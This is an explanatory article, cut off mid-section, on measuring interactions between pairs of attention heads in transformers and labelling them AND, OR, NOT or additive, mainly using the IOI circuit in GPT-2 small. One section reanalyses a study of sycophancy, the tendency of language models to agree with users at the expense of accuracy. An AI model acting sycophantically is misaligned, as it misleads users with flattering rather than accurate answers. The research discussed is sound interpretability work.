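# Labelling pairs of attention heads as AND, OR, NOT or additive, and what pairwise analysis misses

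## How is an interaction between two attention heads measured?

Pairwise head ablation tests whether two attention heads interact in a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. The experimenter switches off each head separately, then both together, and measures the damage to the model's performance each time. The heads interact if the damage from losing both differs from the sum of the damage from losing each one separately. Researchers treat this difference as a clue to how the heads share the work, and describe the pair with terms borrowed mostly from logic gates. A pair is AND if the model needs both heads, OR if either is enough, NOT if one head suppresses the other's effect, and additive if each contributes its own part.

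### Heads and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. In a transformer, each position in the text has its own vector of numbers, called the residual stream, which runs through the network from the first layer to the last. It starts out holding only the token and its position. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so the final stream is the starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers. A final step rescales that sum and converts it into logits.

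A layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. The attention part consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head computes three vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) writes this in the standard notation as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of a key. An output matrix then converts the average into a vector that the head adds to the stream. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions a head reads from, and the values and output matrix determine what it copies from them.

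Heads in the same layer read the same input, and none reads another's output. Heads in later layers do read what earlier heads wrote, so switching off an early head can change what a later head does, but not the reverse. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) relies on this in an experiment on GPT-2 small. The experiment alters two heads in layer 9, then compares heads in layers 10 and 11, which the change can affect, with heads in layer 8 and below, which it cannot. It leaves out the other heads in layer 9.

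The usual test case is GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI described in 2019. It has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all. Researchers name a head by its layer and number within the layer, counting both from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

### A task and a score

Researchers cannot explain everything that 144 heads do, so they explain one behaviour at a time. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Researchers pick a behaviour, a set of prompts that bring it out and a score for how well the model does. They then decide what counts as a component, such as a whole head or a single neuron, and remove components and connections until only those that matter remain. These form a circuit, a part of the network that carries out the behaviour. *Many Circuits, One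 Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit operationally, as a sparse set of components and connections that recovers much of the full model's performance. Under this definition, a different search method may return a different set.

The best-known circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

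Wang and colleagues mostly score the model by its logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It is positive when the model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. GPT-2 small averages 3.56 over 100,000 such prompts and ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name.

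Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the logit difference suits a transformer because it is close to a linear function of the residual stream, which is itself a sum. A head can therefore easily add a fixed amount to the score whatever the other heads are doing. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. The score is also unaffected by anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as a head that only signals that a name should come next. But the score can fall either because the right answer's logit fell or because the wrong answer's logit rose, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the separate logits as well.

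### Ablating a head, and restoring one

Ablating a head, or switching it off, means replacing its output with an uninformative value and letting the rest of the network recompute everything downstream as normal. Choosing that value is the difficult part.

Setting a head's output to zero is the simplest choice, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the network may depend on the head's average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation, so they replaced each output with its average over a reference set of prompts. These prompts kept the original sentence templates but used three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". Because no name occurs twice, the average loses the information that the task requires. It keeps what all the prompts share, such as the fact that the head is passing on a name. They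 also averaged only over sentences from the same template, so that subjects and verbs weren't averaged together.

The third option replaces a head's output with its output on another specific prompt. Experimenters pair each clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, with a corrupted prompt that has the same form but lacks some crucial fact. They run the model on the corrupted prompt, save the head's output, and paste it into the run on the clean prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend this over zeros and averages, partly because the network really produces the pasted value, and partly because the experimenter controls what changes. For example, swapping "Mary" for "Alice" disturbs only the steps of the IOI computation that handle that name, whereas swapping all the names, as above, disturbs every step. The choice of ablation can change the measured interaction, and sometimes the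 label too.

Restoration, or denoising, reverses the experiment. The experimenter runs the model on the corrupted prompt and pastes in a head's output from the clean one. This tests whether the head is enough to bring the behaviour back, whereas ablation tests whether the model needs the head to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

### The heads of the IOI circuit

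Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. They used path patching, which replaces a head's output only along a chosen route through the network. They found 26 heads in seven groups. With everything else ablated, these heads keep 87% of the full model's logit difference.

| Group | Heads | Job |
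|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about each token to the position after it |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", look back to the first and signal the repeat |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repeat by way of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry that signal to the last position and steer the name movers away from "John" |
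| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Do the same but write against the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Take over name moving when the name movers are gone |

The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject, the repeated name. In the example sentence, the previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went". At the second "John", the induction heads detect that information, and the duplicate-token heads detect the first "John" directly. Both output the position of the earlier occurrence. The S-inhibition heads copy this output from the second "John" to the last word, "to", where it changes the name movers' queries so that they attend mostly to "Mary". It is less clear why the model has negative name movers.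 Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads hedge the model's prediction, which lowers its loss when the prediction is wrong.

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads while checking for heads that their search from the output had missed, since these contribute little while the name movers work. They expected the task to fail when they ablated all three name movers together, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching on the ablated model, they found that other heads now wrote the right name to the output. They kept the eight that had an effect above 2%, a threshold they acknowledge is arbitrary, and did not already belong to another group. Only four of the eight closely resemble the name movers in the intact model. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that such group knockouts are no longer standard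 practice, and that this is much of the reason the IOI circuit has become the most common benchmark for methods that locate components.

As MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris note in *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, the experiments by Wang and colleagues established that name movers and backups interact. But Wang and colleagues did not measure the size of that interaction.

### Four runs for one pair

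To put a number on it for heads A and B, the experimenter runs the model on the same prompts four times: intact, with A ablated, with B ablated, and with both ablated. Write Y(S) for the average score when the set S of heads is ablated, and Y(∅) for the intact score. The damage from ablating S is the fall in the score:

D(S) = Y(∅) − Y(S)

Damage can be negative. Ablating a negative name mover, for instance, tends to raise the logit difference. The interaction is the joint damage beyond the sum of the two single damages:

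I(A,B) = D(A,B) − D(A) − D(B)

Suppose the four runs give these invented scores:

| Run | Logit difference | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.0 | |
| A ablated | 2.6 | D(A) = 0.4 |
| B ablated | 2.5 | D(B) = 0.5 |
| A and B ablated | 1.4 | D(A,B) = 1.6 |

Then I(A,B) = 1.6 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.7. This is also the amount by which removing one head changes the importance of the other. In the intact model, removing B lowers the score by 0.5. If A is already gone, removing B lowers the score from 2.6 to 1.4, a drop of 1.2, which is 0.7 more. Similarly, removing A lowers the score by 0.4 when B is present and by 1.1 when B is gone, which is again 0.7 more. The interaction is the same in both directions, so we can't tell from it alone which head influences which.

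The measured interaction depends on whether the model is scored by logit difference or by probability. Suppose two heads each independently add 2 to the logit difference, which is 4 in the intact model. Removing either head lowers the score by 2 and removing both lowers it by 4, so the interaction is correctly zero. If the same model is scored by the probability of "Mary" as against "John", the intact value is 0.98, and it drops to 0.88 without either one of the heads and to 0.50 without both. The single damages are about 0.10 each and the joint damage is 0.48, which gives an interaction of 0.28 even though the heads only add. Logit differences are not perfectly additive either, because the network rescales the residual stream before computing the logits, so the measured interaction is rarely exactly zero.

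Sampling noise can also hide many of the effects of interest. I(A,B) combines four averages, so if each comes from a separate sample of prompts and has a standard error of 0.1, the interaction has a standard error of 0.2. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) reduce this noise by using the same batch of replacement values in all four runs, which they call diamond sampling. A batch that happens to give high scores then does so in every run, and much of the noise cancels. They prove that a shared batch gives a less noisy estimate than four independent batches of the same total size if the covariances between runs that differ by one component have a larger sum than those of the two opposite pairs (intact with both ablated, and A ablated with B ablated). Four pairs differ by one component and only two are opposite, so this condition holds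 if every pair has the same positive covariance.

The definition can also be applied to components other than attention heads and to models other than GPT-2. In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, Khemais (2026) uses the same subtraction for a head and an MLP in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a newer and larger model, and finds a nonzero interaction in three of five IOI instances.

### Why single-head scores are not enough

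Ablating heads one at a time takes much less compute than ablating pairs, because GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 10,296 pairs. However, a list of D(A), D(B) and so on doesn't contain the interactions, because it lacks the score with both heads ablated. In the example above, the single damages of 0.4 and 0.5 are compatible with a joint score of 2.1, which makes I zero, or of 2.4, which makes it −0.3. MacLeod and colleagues give an everyday case, in which a classifier still identifies a long French sentence as French after any one word is replaced with an English one. Each word therefore scores close to zero, even though replacing them all changes the answer.

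Ranking heads by their individual scores assumes that removing head A has the same effect whether or not head B is present. Kadem and Zheng observe that this assumption often fails in neural networks, and that a head's importance then no longer depends on that head alone. Backups make the error systematic, because a head with a good backup looks less important than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backups compensate for about 70% of a lost component's contribution, so a single ablation would detect only about 30%.

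Measuring each head separately can miss interactions, even with several measurements per head. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in some models a dormant backup and an irrelevant head have the same activation, the same gradient (the rate at which the output responds to small changes in the head), and the same effect on the output when ablated alone, which is none. No score built from those measurements can separate the two heads, but when the head that the backup stands in for is removed, only the backup starts to matter. The proof concerns a perfectly dormant backup, an extreme case, but the paper's measurements on the IOI circuit point the same way. Ablating the three name movers lowered the logit difference by just 0.28 from an intact value of 2.57, while ablating them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual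 effects. Adding restoration scores does not help either. Vaidyanathan and colleagues split the joint damage of a set of heads into single-head terms and interactions between heads, and describe the interactions as "invisible to per-head measurement" even when every head's ablation and restoration scores are known.

### The sign of the interaction

A positive I means the effect is superadditive, so ablating both heads does more damage than the two single ablations added together. A negative I means it is subadditive, so ablating both does less damage than that sum. The labelling rules determine how large I must be to count and which label goes with which sign.

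Papers define the interaction differently, so the convention needs stating. Vaidyanathan and colleagues put a minus sign in front of an alternating sum of scores. For two heads, this gives Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(∅) − Y(A,B), which equals I(A,B). Gong and colleagues use the same sign but compute the interaction for the logits of the whole vocabulary at once, so I is the entry for "Mary" minus the entry for "John". Aghilar and colleagues measure a loss, which falls as the model improves, and they list the components that are present rather than those removed. Their difference equals −I. They call a pair synergistic when that difference is positive, so their "synergy" is subadditive damage and their "redundancy" is superadditive damage.

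## Which results count as AND, OR, NOT or additive?

The labels come from idealised pairs of heads that behave exactly like a gate. The four runs give a distinctive pattern of damage for each ideal pair, and a real pair gets the label of the pattern it most resembles.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines three of the four patterns by how a component combines the inputs it takes from several earlier components, called senders. The three are the AND gate, the OR gate and, for the additive case, the ADDER gate, so NOT needs a separate definition.

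### Four ideal pairs

Suppose ablation removes a head's contribution completely, and a working AND or OR gate adds 1 point to the score. In the additive pair, the heads contribute p and q points. In the NOT pair, A would contribute 1 point by itself, and B cancels a fraction b of that.

| Pair | D(A) | D(B) | D(A,B) | I(A,B) | Joint damage ÷ sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
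| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | undefined (1 ÷ 0) |
| Additive | p | q | p + q | 0 | 1 |
| NOT (B suppresses A) | 1 − b | −b | 1 − b | +b | (1 − b) ÷ (1 − 2b) |

With AND, the first ablation removes the whole score, so the second does no further damage. With OR, the score drops only after both heads are ablated. In the NOT row, the intact score is 1 − b. Ablating A lowers it to 0, a damage of 1 − b. Ablating B raises it to 1, a damage of −b. Ablating both also gives 0, because B has nothing to cancel once A is gone. The interaction is therefore (1 − b) − (1 − b) + b = b.

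OR and NOT give I the same sign, so the single damages are needed to tell them apart. Ablating a suppressor improves the score, but ablating one head of an OR pair does not. Looking only at the suppressed head can mislead, because if B cancels all of A's contribution, D(A) is zero and A looks as dispensable as one head of an OR pair. Kadem and Zheng warn that some heads may appear redundant for this reason.

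The NOT label also requires the harm one head does to depend on the other head, so a negative single damage isn't enough. If D(A) = 1 and B subtracts b from the score whatever A does, then D(B) = −b and D(A,B) = 1 − b. I is therefore zero, and the pair is additive even though B is harmful. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the required dependence in GPT-2 small, where ablating the negative name mover 10.7 raises the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model but by only 0.62 when the S-inhibition head 8.6 has also been ablated.

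The AND and OR rows also assume that the heads help produce the right answer. If two heads work against it and either alone can suppress it, their single damages are 0 and 0 and their joint damage is −1, so I = −1, the sign of AND. If they can suppress it only together, all three damages are −1 and I = +1, the sign of OR. A negative interaction therefore needs to be checked against the single damages, just as a positive one does.

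### Restoring heads reverses the signs

Researchers can test the same pairs by restoration. Let x be 1 if A gives its normal output and 0 if it doesn't, and let y do the same for B. Any four scores then fit the formula

score = k + p·x + q·y + r·x·y

where r is the part that appears only when both heads work. Ablation starts from x = y = 1. It gives damages of p + r, q + r and jointly p + q + r, so I = −r. Restoration starts from x = y = 0 and gives gains of p, q and jointly p + q + r. The joint gain beyond the sum of the single gains is +r.

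| Pair | Gain from restoring A | Gain from restoring B | Gain from restoring both | Joint gain beyond the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Additive | p | q | p + q | 0 |
| NOT (B suppresses A) | 1 | 0 | 1 − b | −b |

"Superadditive" thus points to OR or NOT when it describes damage, and to AND when it describes gains.

Heimersheim and Nanda give a toy example of an AND, an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds only if it receives both the head's output and the vector for "Peace". Corrupting either input breaks the completion, and corrupting the other as well does no further damage. In a run on random words, restoring only one input has no effect, but restoring both brings "Prize" back.

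Whether a search uses ablation or restoration affects which heads it finds. Chen and colleagues show that ablating connections one at a time finds all the senders of AND and ADDER gates but not all the senders of OR gates, because removing one sender of an OR gate changes nothing. Restoration finds all the senders of OR and ADDER gates but misses senders of AND gates.

In a real network the two experiments are not exact mirror images, because an ablation run leaves the rest of the model working on the clean prompt, while a restoration run leaves it working on the corrupted one. The same formula may therefore not fit both. The reversal also fails if one head takes input from the other. Suppose A feeds B, and only B writes to the output. Ablating either head lowers performance by 1, and so does ablating both, so I = −1. But restoring either head brings the whole behaviour back, because a restored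 A feeds B and a restored output of B already contains what A supplied. Restoring both gains 1, while the separate gains sum to 2, so I is again −1. The same value makes this pair look like AND under ablation and OR under restoration.

### Why "redundancy" and "synergy" can mean opposite things

Many papers use "redundancy" and "synergy" where others use gate names. Ordinarily, a redundant part is a spare, and synergy means that two things achieve more together than separately. These words become confusing when researchers apply them to damage.

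*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) tests language models trained further on medical material. It ablates attention heads and selected MLP components, called anchors, separately and together. It subtracts the sum of the single effects from the joint effect, as I does, and calls a positive result synergy and a negative one redundancy. In one model, AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect was 1.806 below the sum of 7.628, which the paper interprets as pronounced redundancy between heads and anchors. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) follows the same convention for a transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. It ablates all 15 pairs of six heads. Ablating heads 0.1 and 0.2 separately causes damages that sum to 2.244, but ablating them together causes only 0.732, and the paper calls them the most strongly redundant pair.

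Both papers correctly argue that the two effects overlap, so the second ablation has less left to destroy. Two parts of an AND gate also overlap in this sense, since removing either one destroys the same result, but neither is a spare for the other. Spares give the opposite pattern, in which removing one does little damage and removing both does a lot. Gong and colleagues use "redundant" in this sense when they call the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small a redundant module, because the joint damage is nearly twice the sum of the separate damages. They report that a random set of the same number of heads is roughly additive.

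Studies that measure gains get results in the same direction as Gong and colleagues, because spares improve the model less together than their separate gains would suggest. This is why redundancy corresponds to a positive I for Aghilar and colleagues. *Emotion Is Not External Knowledge* (2026) also measures gains. It combines two methods of adjusting attention heads, PASTA and SIAB, and expresses the joint gain as a percentage of the summed gains. Anything below 100% counts as "redundancy or interference". Moving the PASTA heads to early layers, far from the SIAB heads, lowered the figure from 95.8% to 79.4% in Gemma3 and from 118.5% to 70.0% in Qwen3. OR and NOT both predict a figure below 100% for gains, whereas the same percentage for damages would suggest AND.

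Even the more natural usage does not separate OR from NOT. In Aghilar and colleagues' extended analysis of 26 heads in the IOI circuit, pairs of a negative name mover and an S-inhibition head appear strongly redundant, with redundancy exceeding synergy by 0.877 on average. But these heads do different jobs and are not substitutes. NOT is the better description because the negative name movers lower the score.

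### Backup heads in a study of sycophancy

The choice of label can change the conclusion about a model. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, study sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They gave Gemma-2-9B-it 948 situations involving social pressure and told it to play people who give in for different reasons. For a persona that agrees out of warmth, they set pairs of heads to zero and measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the model's next-token probabilities move from those of the intact model. The intact model's divergence from itself is zero, so the KL divergence can serve directly as the damage.

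| Heads | Joint damage | Sum of single damages | Ratio | Label in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.9 and 22.3 | 0.032 | 0.018 | 1.740 | Synergistic |
| 26.6 and 22.9 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 1.507 | Synergistic |
| 26.6 and 22.3 | 0.015 | 0.011 | 1.426 | Synergistic |
| 22.9 and 18.5 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.277 | Strongly redundant |
| 22.10 and 22.11 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.235 | Strongly redundant |
| 22.3 and 18.5 | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.161 | Strongly redundant |

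The measured ratios for 22.10, 22.11 and 18.5 don't fit Jain and colleagues' description of them as "mutually substitutable backup heads" that compensate for one another. Ablating one such head should do little damage and ablating a pair should do a lot, giving a ratio above 1. The measured ratios are between 0.16 and 0.28, below even the 0.5 of an ideal AND pair. The larger of two damages is always at least half their sum, so a ratio under 0.5 means that ablating both heads does less damage than ablating the more damaging one alone. In a separate list of single-head results, 22.10 and 22.11 score 0.005 and 0.011, both above the 0.004 for ablating them together. That would make sense if the outputs of the two heads balance each other, so that the model performs better with neither than with only one.

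The same objection applies to a larger group of six heads. Ablating all six together gave a ratio of 0.176, which Jain and colleagues attribute to the heads compensating for each other, but a head set to zero cannot compensate for anything.

If any of the pairs are backups, the "synergistic" ones are better candidates, since their damage is superadditive. But the KL divergence makes that uncertain too, because for small changes it grows roughly with the square of the shift in the logits. If two additive heads push the logits equally far in the same direction, together they shift them twice as far as either does alone, so the joint KL divergence is four times each single one and the ratio is 2. If they push equally far in opposite directions, the shifts cancel and the ratio is 0. All six ratios lie between 0 and 2, so purely additive heads could have produced every one of them.

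The KL divergence also hides suppression, because it is never negative and any change registers as damage. In an ideal NOT pair, removing A shifts the logits by 1 − b, removing B shifts them by b in the other direction, and removing both shifts them by 1 − b. With b = 2/3, the squared shifts are 1/9, 4/9 and 1/9. The ratio of the joint value to the sum of the single values is then 0.2, which is in the range that Jain and colleagues call strongly redundant. Their results are evidence against backups, but distinguishing balanced, opposed and suppressive pairs would require a signed score, such as the logit difference between an agreeing and a disagreeing answer.

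### What heads carry and what their removal does

Redundancy and synergy have a third meaning in information theory, which concerns what the heads' activations reveal about the output. Mechanistic Validity's *A08 — Partial Information Decomposition* documents a tool that measures them for pairs of heads. It starts from mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activations of both heads reduces uncertainty about a target such as the logit difference. It then splits that amount into four parts:

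- redundancy, which either head provides
- information unique to the first head
- information unique to the second head
- synergy, which only the two together provide

This calculation doesn't involve switching a head off, and it can't replace the ablation labels. Suppose two heads are each on in a random half of prompts, independently of each other. If the output is an AND of the two, knowing one head's state provides 0.31 bits of information about the output, and knowing both provides 0.81. The numbers are identical for an OR, because swapping "on" and "off" turns one gate into the other and mutual information doesn't depend on what the states are called. Any way of splitting the information that doesn't depend on those names therefore gives the same result for AND and OR, although their ablation interactions have opposite signs.

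Activations can also contain information that later layers never use. If two heads both carry a name but the rest of the model uses only one head's output, their redundancy is high and their ablation interaction is zero. A dormant backup carries no relevant information in intact runs, so the decomposition shows no redundancy, while ablation reveals an OR. Mechanistic Validity suggests using the decomposition to find out whether a head with no ablation effect has a backup or is irrelevant. That works only if the backup already carries the same information in intact runs.

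By default, the tool sorts each head's activations into eight bins, which makes 64 combinations for a pair even before counting the target. Its example command uses only 40 prompts, fewer than one per combination. Mechanistic Validity acknowledges that finer bins need more data, and that the balance of redundancy and synergy depends on the chosen target.

Aghilar and colleagues keep the same terms but define them through interventions, because they argue that observation alone can't tell synergy from redundancy. For each head, they measure the gain from adding it to every possible set of other heads. The smallest gain is the head's uniqueness. Its redundancy is its gain when added alone minus its uniqueness, and its synergy is its largest gain minus its gain when added alone. Each head of an ideal AND pair has a synergy of 1, and each head of an ideal OR pair has a redundancy of 1. In a NOT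 pair, both heads have a redundancy of b, but the suppressor has a uniqueness of −b. This negative uniqueness distinguishes NOT from OR, which the sign of I can't do.

### A rule for real measurements

No published study appears to sort pairs of attention heads into all four classes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues come closest, with examples of dependence, backup, conditional harm and near-zero interaction, but they interpret heads whose functions were already known and don't apply a fixed rule. Chen and colleagues use a rule that compares two circuits, but it sorts connections rather than pairs of heads and has no NOT class. The four-label scheme therefore combines separate lines of work, and researchers who use it have to choose the cut-offs. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud notes that the field has no standard statistical framework for such claims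 and proposes that researchers register their predictions before generating test data. For labels, this would mean fixing the cut-offs before looking at the pairs.

The rule needs a confidence interval for I. Since all four runs use the same prompts, the experimenter can compute I for each prompt, take the average, and get the interval from the spread. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) reports intervals of this kind for groups of IOI heads. The difference between two of its interactions is 0.75 with heads replaced by their averages (95% interval 0.56 to 0.93) and 0.41 with heads set to zero (0.21 to 0.61). The sizes are quite different, but both intervals exclude zero.

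An interaction whose confidence interval excludes zero can still be too small to matter. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report 36 pairs with negative interactions whose 95% intervals all exclude zero, but the weakest is −0.004, on a task where the intact logit difference is above 3. The rule therefore needs a tolerance, t, below which an interaction is treated as negligible. One option is 5% of the intact score. A pair is additive only if the whole interval for I lies between −t and t. If the interval contains zero but extends beyond either limit, the experiment needs more prompts.

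The remaining labels depend on how close the pair is to an ideal gate:

| Label | Interval for I | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Entirely between −t and t | None |
| AND | Entirely below −t | Both single damages are above t. The size of I is more than half the smaller single damage, and exceeds it by no more than t. |
| OR | Entirely above t | Neither single damage is below −t. I is more than half the joint damage. |
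| NOT (B suppresses A) | Entirely above t | D(B) is below −t and D(A) is not. I is more than half the size of D(B), and exceeds it by no more than t. |
| Unclassified | Anything else | |

The cut-off of one half is the midpoint between no interaction and an ideal gate, so imperfect gates can count. Suppose a backup head makes up 70% of a lost head's contribution. Removing the main head then does damage of 0.3, removing the backup does none, and removing both does damage of 1. The interaction is 0.7, so the pair is OR. The invented pair with damages of 0.4 and 0.5 separately and 1.6 jointly also has an interaction of 0.7, but that is only 44% of the joint damage, so the pair stays unclassified as a mixture of OR and additive. Heads 8.6 and 10.7 only just qualify as NOT, with an interaction of 0.63 against a threshold of 0.625. A result that close should carry a warning. Repeating the classification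 on random resamples of the prompts would show how often the label changes.

The limits on how far the interaction I may exceed a single damage are meant to catch heads whose ablation helps in one setting and hurts in another. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the backup name mover 11.2 improves the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model but lowers it by 0.24 once the three name movers have been ablated. If the name movers are treated as one component, I is 0.60. The head acts as a suppressor in the intact model and as a backup without the name movers, so neither label alone would be right. The jet-tagger heads 0.1 and 0.2 fail the test for AND in a similar way, since their interaction of −1.512 is larger in magnitude than the smaller single damage can be.

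The rule uses the difference I rather than the ratio of joint to summed damage, because the sum is zero for an ideal OR pair and for a NOT pair with b = 1/2, which leaves the ratio undefined. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* also bases its main finding on the difference, because ratios are unstable when the sum is small. Khemais divides the absolute value of I by the sum of the absolute single damages. This avoids most divisions by zero but discards the sign of I, so a value such as 0.124, reported for one IOI prompt, could come from an AND, OR or NOT pair.

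Testing many pairs also produces false positives. If none of GPT-2 small's 10,296 pairs interacted, about 515 of the 95% intervals would still exclude zero by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of pairs. Each interval then extends about 4.6 standard errors either side of the estimate, instead of the 1.96 used for a single pair. Fewer pairs will qualify for any label, including additive, which requires the whole interval to fit inside the tolerance. Testing only 36 pairs chosen in advance reduces the 4.6 to about 3.2.

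## Can the labels be found without ablating every pair?

Labelling every pair of heads in GPT-2 small takes 10,441 runs on each prompt: one intact, 144 with a single head ablated and 10,296 with two. Testing heads individually takes only 290 runs: two unmodified runs, plus two for each head, one that ablates it on the clean prompt and one that restores it on the corrupted prompt. Comparing a head's two results can show that it interacts with something, and often whether the interaction resembles AND or OR. This method doesn't identify the other head, and it misses some interactions.

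### Comparing ablation with restoration

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the idea with an imaginary circuit of three components, A, B and C, inside a larger network. C reads from A and B, and only C connects to the output. In one version C needs both inputs (C = A AND B), and in the other it needs just one (C = A OR B). Changing one component at a time has these effects on the behaviour:

| Component | AND: ablate | AND: restore | OR: ablate | OR: restore |
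|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lost | No effect | No effect | Back |
| B | Lost | No effect | No effect | Back |
| C | Lost | Back | Lost | Back |

Single ablations therefore find the inputs of an AND but miss those of an OR, and single restorations do the reverse. Every test finds C because the whole behaviour passes through it. C's clean output contains what A and B supplied, so restoring C recovers the behaviour even while A and B stay corrupted.

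In the previous section's formula, score = k + p·x + q·y + r·x·y, ablating A costs p + r, restoring it gains p, and I(A,B) is −r. Therefore,

I(A,B) = gain from restoring A − damage from ablating A

This gives the correct value for all four ideal pairs. It requires no joint ablation, because A and B both have their corrupted outputs in the corrupted run. But the equation is exact only if A and B are the only components whose outputs differ between the two prompts. In a real model, a corrupted prompt changes the outputs of many components, so the subtraction gives the interaction between A and everything else that changed.

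### Sorting connections into gates

Chen and colleagues turn the comparison into a search method and apply it to edges, the connections between components. Each edge runs from a sender to a receiver, which takes the sender's output as part of its input. Senders and receivers can be attention heads, MLPs or smaller parts, such as a head's query, key and value. Ablating an edge replaces the sender's output only in that receiver's input.

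The gates describe how the receiver's effect on the output depends on its senders, using the same AND, OR and additive patterns as before. In the first version of the paper, Chen and colleagues assume that the receiver connects directly to the output, because further gates in between would make each gate's effect hard to isolate.

The method builds two circuits for the same task, one by ablation and one by restoration. Edges that appear only in the ablation circuit count as AND, edges that appear only in the restoration circuit count as OR, and edges in both count as ADDER. Building both circuits takes at most twice the computation of finding one, whereas testing every combination of N components would take about 2ᴺ runs.

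Chen and colleagues combine this rule with three existing ways of finding a circuit:

- ACDC, the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, works backwards from the output and removes one edge at a time. The edge stays out if its removal raises the KL divergence from the full model by less than a set threshold.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of each edge from a gradient, with all other edges intact.
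- EdgePruning learns a weight for every edge at once, looking for a small set of edges that reproduces the model's output.

When the search uses ablation, the three methods treat an OR gate with two senders differently. ACDC discards the first edge it tries, because the other is enough to activate the gate, and then has to keep the second. EdgePruning also keeps only one edge, because adding the other would enlarge the circuit without improving it. EAP finds neither, because each edge appears to have no effect while the other is intact. With restoration, the same happens to AND gates.

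Chen and colleagues confirm these predictions in a toy transformer with one layer and two heads. Each head outputs 1, and a final unit receives the sum x. If the unit computes ReLU(x − 1), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, it outputs 1 only when both heads work, which makes it an AND. If it computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x), it outputs 1 when at least one head works, which makes it an OR.

### Tests on GPT-2 small

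The main tests use GPT-2 small on three tasks, which are IOI, greater-than and agreement. In the greater-than task, the model completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" so that the second year is later than the first. In the agreement task, it continues "Many girls insulted" with "themselves".

The most direct check of the labels uses the IOI task. Chen and colleagues pick one or two edges of the same class that enter the same receiver, remove them, and measure the change in the output, repeating this 30 times for each receiver. They report how much of the receiver's effect remains, as a KL divergence. Subtracting each value from the one with both edges in place gives the damage:

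| Class | Damage, first edge | Damage, second edge | Damage, both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.50 | −0.44 |
| OR | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.28 | +0.26 |
| ADDER | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.65 | +0.03 |

All three rows are close to the ideal patterns. The single removals are weak evidence for the labels, because the sorting already selects AND edges for their large effect under ablation and OR edges for their small one. The joint removals are a better test, and their results match the labels. But KL divergence can distort interactions, as it may have in the sycophancy study, so the near-zero interaction in the ADDER row doesn't establish that those edges' effects add in the logit difference.

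The other tests concern whole circuits. A circuit is complete if it contains everything that contributes to the task, so removing it should ruin the model's performance. Chen and colleagues compare ablation circuits, restoration circuits and circuits from a combined search that counts both effects, always with the same number of edges. The table gives the model's accuracy on IOI after they remove each circuit, so a lower number means a more complete circuit.

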